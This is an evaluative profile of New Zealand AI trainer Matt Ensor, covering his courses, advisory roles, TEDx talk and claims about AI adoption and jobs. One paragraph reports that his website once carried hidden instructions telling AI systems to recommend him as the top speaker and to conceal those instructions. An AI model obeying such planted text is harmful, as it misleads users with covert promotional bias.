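Ensor has worked full-time since July 2024 on helping organisations use generative AI, according to ITS New Zealand. He does this through his company, Kia Ora AI, and also teaches for Engineering New Zealand and the Institute of Directors. Both organisations mention him on their websites, so his current work is easier to confirm than much of what he did at FranklyAI.

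### Kia Ora AI

Kia Ora AI provides teaching and advice. As of 30 October 2026, Ensor's home page, *Practical AI where judgement matters*, lists conference talks with live demonstrations, staff training ranging from short briefings to full-day workshops, and sessions for boards and executives on strategy, risk and accountability. The staff training covers where AI can save time or improve quality, and what people need to check before they rely on a result.

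He says he works with government organisations, professional firms and several industries, but he names only the two professional bodies as clients. The page does not include the number of people he has trained, though it has anonymous comments from attendees at a May 2026 session. One complained that other AI presentations had "talked a massive game" and left them with nothing to apply, and rated Ensor's the best in two years. These comments are decent evidence that he is a practical and entertaining speaker, but not that anyone worked differently afterwards.

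In copies from December 2025 to March 2026, several pages of Ensor's website, including *My TEDx talk* and *Welcome to MattEnsorAI*, ended with instructions for AI systems to recommend him as the top choice of AI speaker or trainer and not to mention the instructions. The October 2026 home page no longer has them, but they are a reason to check AI-written descriptions of him against other sources. The March copy also had a testimonial from "Jane Doe" of "ABC Corporation", apparently placeholder names.

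In *My Story*, another page of the website, Ensor writes that he "didn't set out to work in AI", and that the rise of generative AI led him to concentrate on its adoption and governance. He also dates his AI work in engineering to 2018, which fits the record, since he presented his consultation chatbot that November. The two statements are compatible if the first explains only his present specialism, but anyone who reads only the first will think he started working in AI when ChatGPT appeared. The academyEX biography overstates his early experience with generative AI. It says that in 2018 he began exploring "what has become Generative AI", but his first agents ran on older language tools. Ensor also writes that he has been at Kia Ora AI since 2014, which is almost certainly a slip for 2024.

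### Courses for engineers

Engineering New Zealand, the professional body for the country's engineers, runs two courses on generative AI and lists Ensor as the presenter of both. The shorter is a one-hour webinar, *Getting practical with Generative AI*, which cost members NZ$80 in September 2026. It is for engineers and designers at any level, and one of its aims is to help them choose suitable tools for their organisations. Ensor spends ten minutes on the recent history of the technology and half an hour on what it can now do. He then demonstrates how to create AI agents for technical work (programs that use an AI model to carry out a task in several steps), and the session ends with questions.

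The longer course, *Exploring the Power of Generative AI*, takes a full day and cost members NZ$900 in Queenstown in November 2026. Participants use the tools, build agents, work through case studies in groups and take home a workbook. The course also covers ethics, privacy and governance. Beginners can attend, although the organisers describe it as a course for professionals who want to "move beyond awareness".

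Ensor writes that few people are "asked to design how a whole profession is trained" in AI. Engineering New Zealand confirms that he presents the courses but does not say who designed them. "A whole profession" is also too broad, because Engineering New Zealand's AI training guide lists his webinar for newcomers, alongside a free University of Helsinki course. For practitioners and engineers who want to build AI systems, it recommends other providers' courses. Most engineers may well need help at the introductory level he teaches.

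He is also one of 17 people on the body's AI Advisory Committee, which its chief executive, Richard Templer, chairs. The others include academics, consultants and two of Beca's AI and digital staff. According to the *Advisory Committee on AI Terms of Reference*, the members are volunteers who meet monthly, mostly online. The committee advises on how AI may affect the profession, recommends policies and training, and reports to the governing board twice a year. The terms forbid members to discuss prices, tenders or particular contracts with one another, but contain no rule for members who, like Ensor, teach the body's courses.

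Who said what in the committee's meetings is confidential, so Ensor's influence is hard to isolate. The committee's best-known product is probably *Navigating AI's Future in Engineering* (2024), a paper that Engineering New Zealand prepared for its board with the committee's input. It warns that engineers without AI literacy may be "sidelined". It recommends teaching AI at every stage of an engineer's education and making a basic understanding of it part of the assessment for chartered engineers, who would stay responsible for any work they did with AI. Ensor would probably agree with much of this, but the paper is a collective document.

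### Directors and students

The Institute of Directors, the professional body for board members, lists Ensor as its subject matter expert on AI. He says he helped design its one-day course, *AI Governance Essentials*, and facilitates it. The course page does not name the facilitators, but one participant praises "Matt" in a testimonial for the tools he demonstrated. Together with the institute's listing, this is good evidence that Ensor teaches the course, though only he mentions helping to design it.

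The course is open to all directors and costs members NZ$1,120 for the 2027 dates in Auckland, Christchurch and Wellington. It first explains how generative AI, machine learning and automation work, then covers business case studies and New Zealand's legal setting. Directors learn to identify risks such as bias, security weaknesses and breaches of regulation, and to tell which decisions about AI belong to the board and which to managers. They leave with policy templates and a five-step plan. Teaching directors differs from teaching engineers because directors seldom need to build an agent but do need to know what to ask the people who have built one. Ensor has also announced a keynote on AI and governance at the annual conference of the Global Network of Director Institutes.

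On his website, Ensor says he is an adjunct associate professor in the University of Auckland's civil and environmental engineering department and teaches applied AI in the course ENGGEN 720. An adjunct is usually a practitioner who teaches part-time. This is the least certain of his roles because his website is the only source for it, though it is plausible for an Auckland graduate with his experience. He does not describe the course content.

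### The TEDx talk

In 2024 Ensor gave a talk called "How AI can shape the future of human connections" at a TEDx event, a local conference run under licence from TED. According to his own summary, he argued that AI can help people understand each other better, even across significant cultural and social divides. He supported this with personal stories and research.

The idea follows from Frankly, whose mission statement was "no voice left behind". Ensor had also presented a related idea to a business audience in *Positioning NZ organisations for competitive advantage*, slides from 4 September 2023. He asked in the slides who was more empathetic online, "You or Generative AI?", and cited a paper by J. W. Ayers in *JAMA Internal Medicine*.

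Ensor's own trials support only part of the argument. Tala's testers found it less daunting to give their views in Samoan, which may help a council to hear them. But the understanding must be mutual, and no published account of Frankly measures whether anyone came to see another group differently.

### New Zealand's slow adoption of AI

In the September 2023 slides, Ensor also wrote that working in AI is "like being a dog with your head out the window", because everything rushes past while the others in the car feel nothing. He then asked why New Zealand was "lagging behind in adopting AI".

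His evidence was a survey of small businesses in five countries for the employment adviser Employsure. It found that 65% of small and medium New Zealand firms had not used AI, and that the country was behind Australia and Canada. But the same slide showed New Zealand level with Canada in the share of employees who said their business used AI regularly. The share in both countries, and in Britain, was half Ireland's figure of about 10%. Ensor worried more about competition. He said one of Beca's motives was a fear that global rivals would bring in AI that Beca could not get. He estimated that about 35% of Beca's staff already used FranklyAI regularly.

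The government came to the same conclusion in its AI strategy of July 2025. MBIE cited a 2024 survey in which 68% of small and medium New Zealand firms had no plans to evaluate or invest in AI. In Australia, 38% were not planning to adopt it. The survey questions differed somewhat, but the gap was wide enough to make Ensor's claim reasonable at the time.

It is now out of date. Xinhua's *New Zealand businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026) covers an official survey in which 52% of businesses were using AI and another 18% planned to. These are the best figures available because the survey was compulsory and large. According to MBIE's *Survey of Business Operations 2026* (2026), 9,904 businesses with six or more employees completed it in June and July, about half of those invited.

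New Zealand seems to have roughly caught up with Australia in business use of AI. The Australian bank NAB (2026) found in July that 40% of small and medium Australian firms were actively using AI. *New Zealand small businesses adopt AI as hold-outs shrink* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a survey for the lender Prospa that put the New Zealand figure at 59%, up from 50% six months earlier, but this includes the 19% of firms that were only experimenting. Without them, the New Zealand figure is also 40%. Older official Australian data point the same way. In *Business adoption of Artificial Intelligence accelerates in 2024–25*, the Australian Bureau of Statistics put adoption at 38% in the leading industry, information, media and telecommunications. Differences in the size of the firms and the wording of the questions could account for some of these results.

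Ensor's complaint is defensible if it is about how deeply organisations use AI. Datacom's *2026 State of AI Index* (2026) found that 91% of larger organisations used some form of AI, up from 66% in 2024, while the share using it to transform their core operations had fallen in a year from 8% to 4%. Datacom sells AI consulting and surveyed only 207 leaders, so a fall of four percentage points amounts to a handful of answers. The broader finding that most organisations are at an early stage is more reliable, since 81% were still exploring AI or putting it in place. In Prospa's research, only 7% of small firms said AI was strategically important and integrated across several functions. Ensor's training is for organisations that have AI tools but have not yet worked out what to do with them.

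### Skills and jobs

Ensor has long held that engineers should learn to use AI themselves. In an undated interview from when he ran engagement for Beca.ai, he told ACE New Zealand that the industry needed to "upskill its engineers, and not merely bring in AI experts". He thought engineers picked up the concepts quickly, and that those with basic skills could better see where AI would help a client. He wanted firms to reward staff who taught themselves. He returned to the theme in an undated episode of HERA's podcast *Stirring the Pot*, "Skill up or sit out?", which covered what AI means for construction and the risk of being left behind.

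The argument is strongest for finding uses and checking results, which depend on knowing the engineering, and weaker for building reliable systems. Ensor said in the same interview that firms must develop things themselves to gain a real advantage, but a day's training will not prepare most engineers to do that. Beca relied on a technical lead for its Māori-language agent. Ensor now sells the kind of training he recommends, though he held the view years before he had a training company.

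Ensor told Microsoft in August 2023, "I always say AI won't take your job. Unless you're not using it." He had watched junior staff use AI for tasks they had previously done by hand, and believed they learned faster because they could review more material.

The first half of the claim has held up fairly well in New Zealand. In the 2026 official survey, nearly 90% of the businesses using AI reported no change in overall employment, while almost 60% said it had made workers more productive. But a firm's headcount can stay the same while who it employs changes, and these are employers' own reports from an early stage of adoption. An earlier survey by the AI Forum suggests that job losses may come through reduced hiring. In *AI Adoption Surges Across New Zealand*, the forum's summary of results from early 2025, only 7% of respondents said AI had replaced workers, but 40% said they needed fewer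 new hires.

That fits poorly with the second half, in which Ensor implies that people can protect themselves by using AI. The advice may help someone who already has a job, but it does much less for a graduate whom no firm will hire, however skilled with the tools. The idea that non-users are the ones at risk also works better as encouragement to learn than as a forecast, because it is untested by these surveys, which don't compare workers who use AI with colleagues who don't.

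### Governance and regulation

In *My Story*, an undated page he wrote after he left Beca, Ensor now says that "unmanaged AI is unmanaged risk" and that the answer is competence "rather than fear or hype". He asks of any tool whether it works, how anyone knows, and who is answerable if it fails. He is optimistic about organisations that have clear governance, and sees no need to panic or rush.

In 2023, when he was selling software, Ensor told Microsoft that FranklyAI gave staff "guardrails so they can't get it wrong where it matters". He now teaches people to expect errors and look for them. The newer position is sounder, though it is in tension with the master switch that let employers turn off FranklyAI's log.

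One of his own demonstrations shows the need for judgement. In the September 2023 slides, a chatbot called BrushUp.Chat had collected comments, probably invented, about a dental practice, and a model summarised them. They included a serious claim that a dentist had pulled the wrong tooth and a remark that the model flagged as a possible threat. When the user asked for the best thing to do now, the model recommended better communication and patient education, although most practice managers would have dealt with the claim about the wrong tooth first.

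Competence of this kind helps more with Ensor's first two questions than with his third. A well-trained employee can catch a bad answer, but only the organisation can decide who is accountable for it. Datacom found that 66% of New Zealand firms had provided AI training in the past year and 22% had a dedicated AI leadership role, which suggests that they are weaker on accountability. The second figure probably overstates the gap, because a firm can assign responsibility without creating such a role, but it still supports Ensor's decision to teach boards as well as staff.

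All of this concerns what organisations should do for themselves. Ensor does not appear to have commented publicly on the July 2025 strategy, AI legislation or catastrophic risks from AI, and the AI Forum's positions on these matters are not evidence of his. He came closest in the 2021 infrastructure study, in which he and his three co-authors called for anticipatory regulation.
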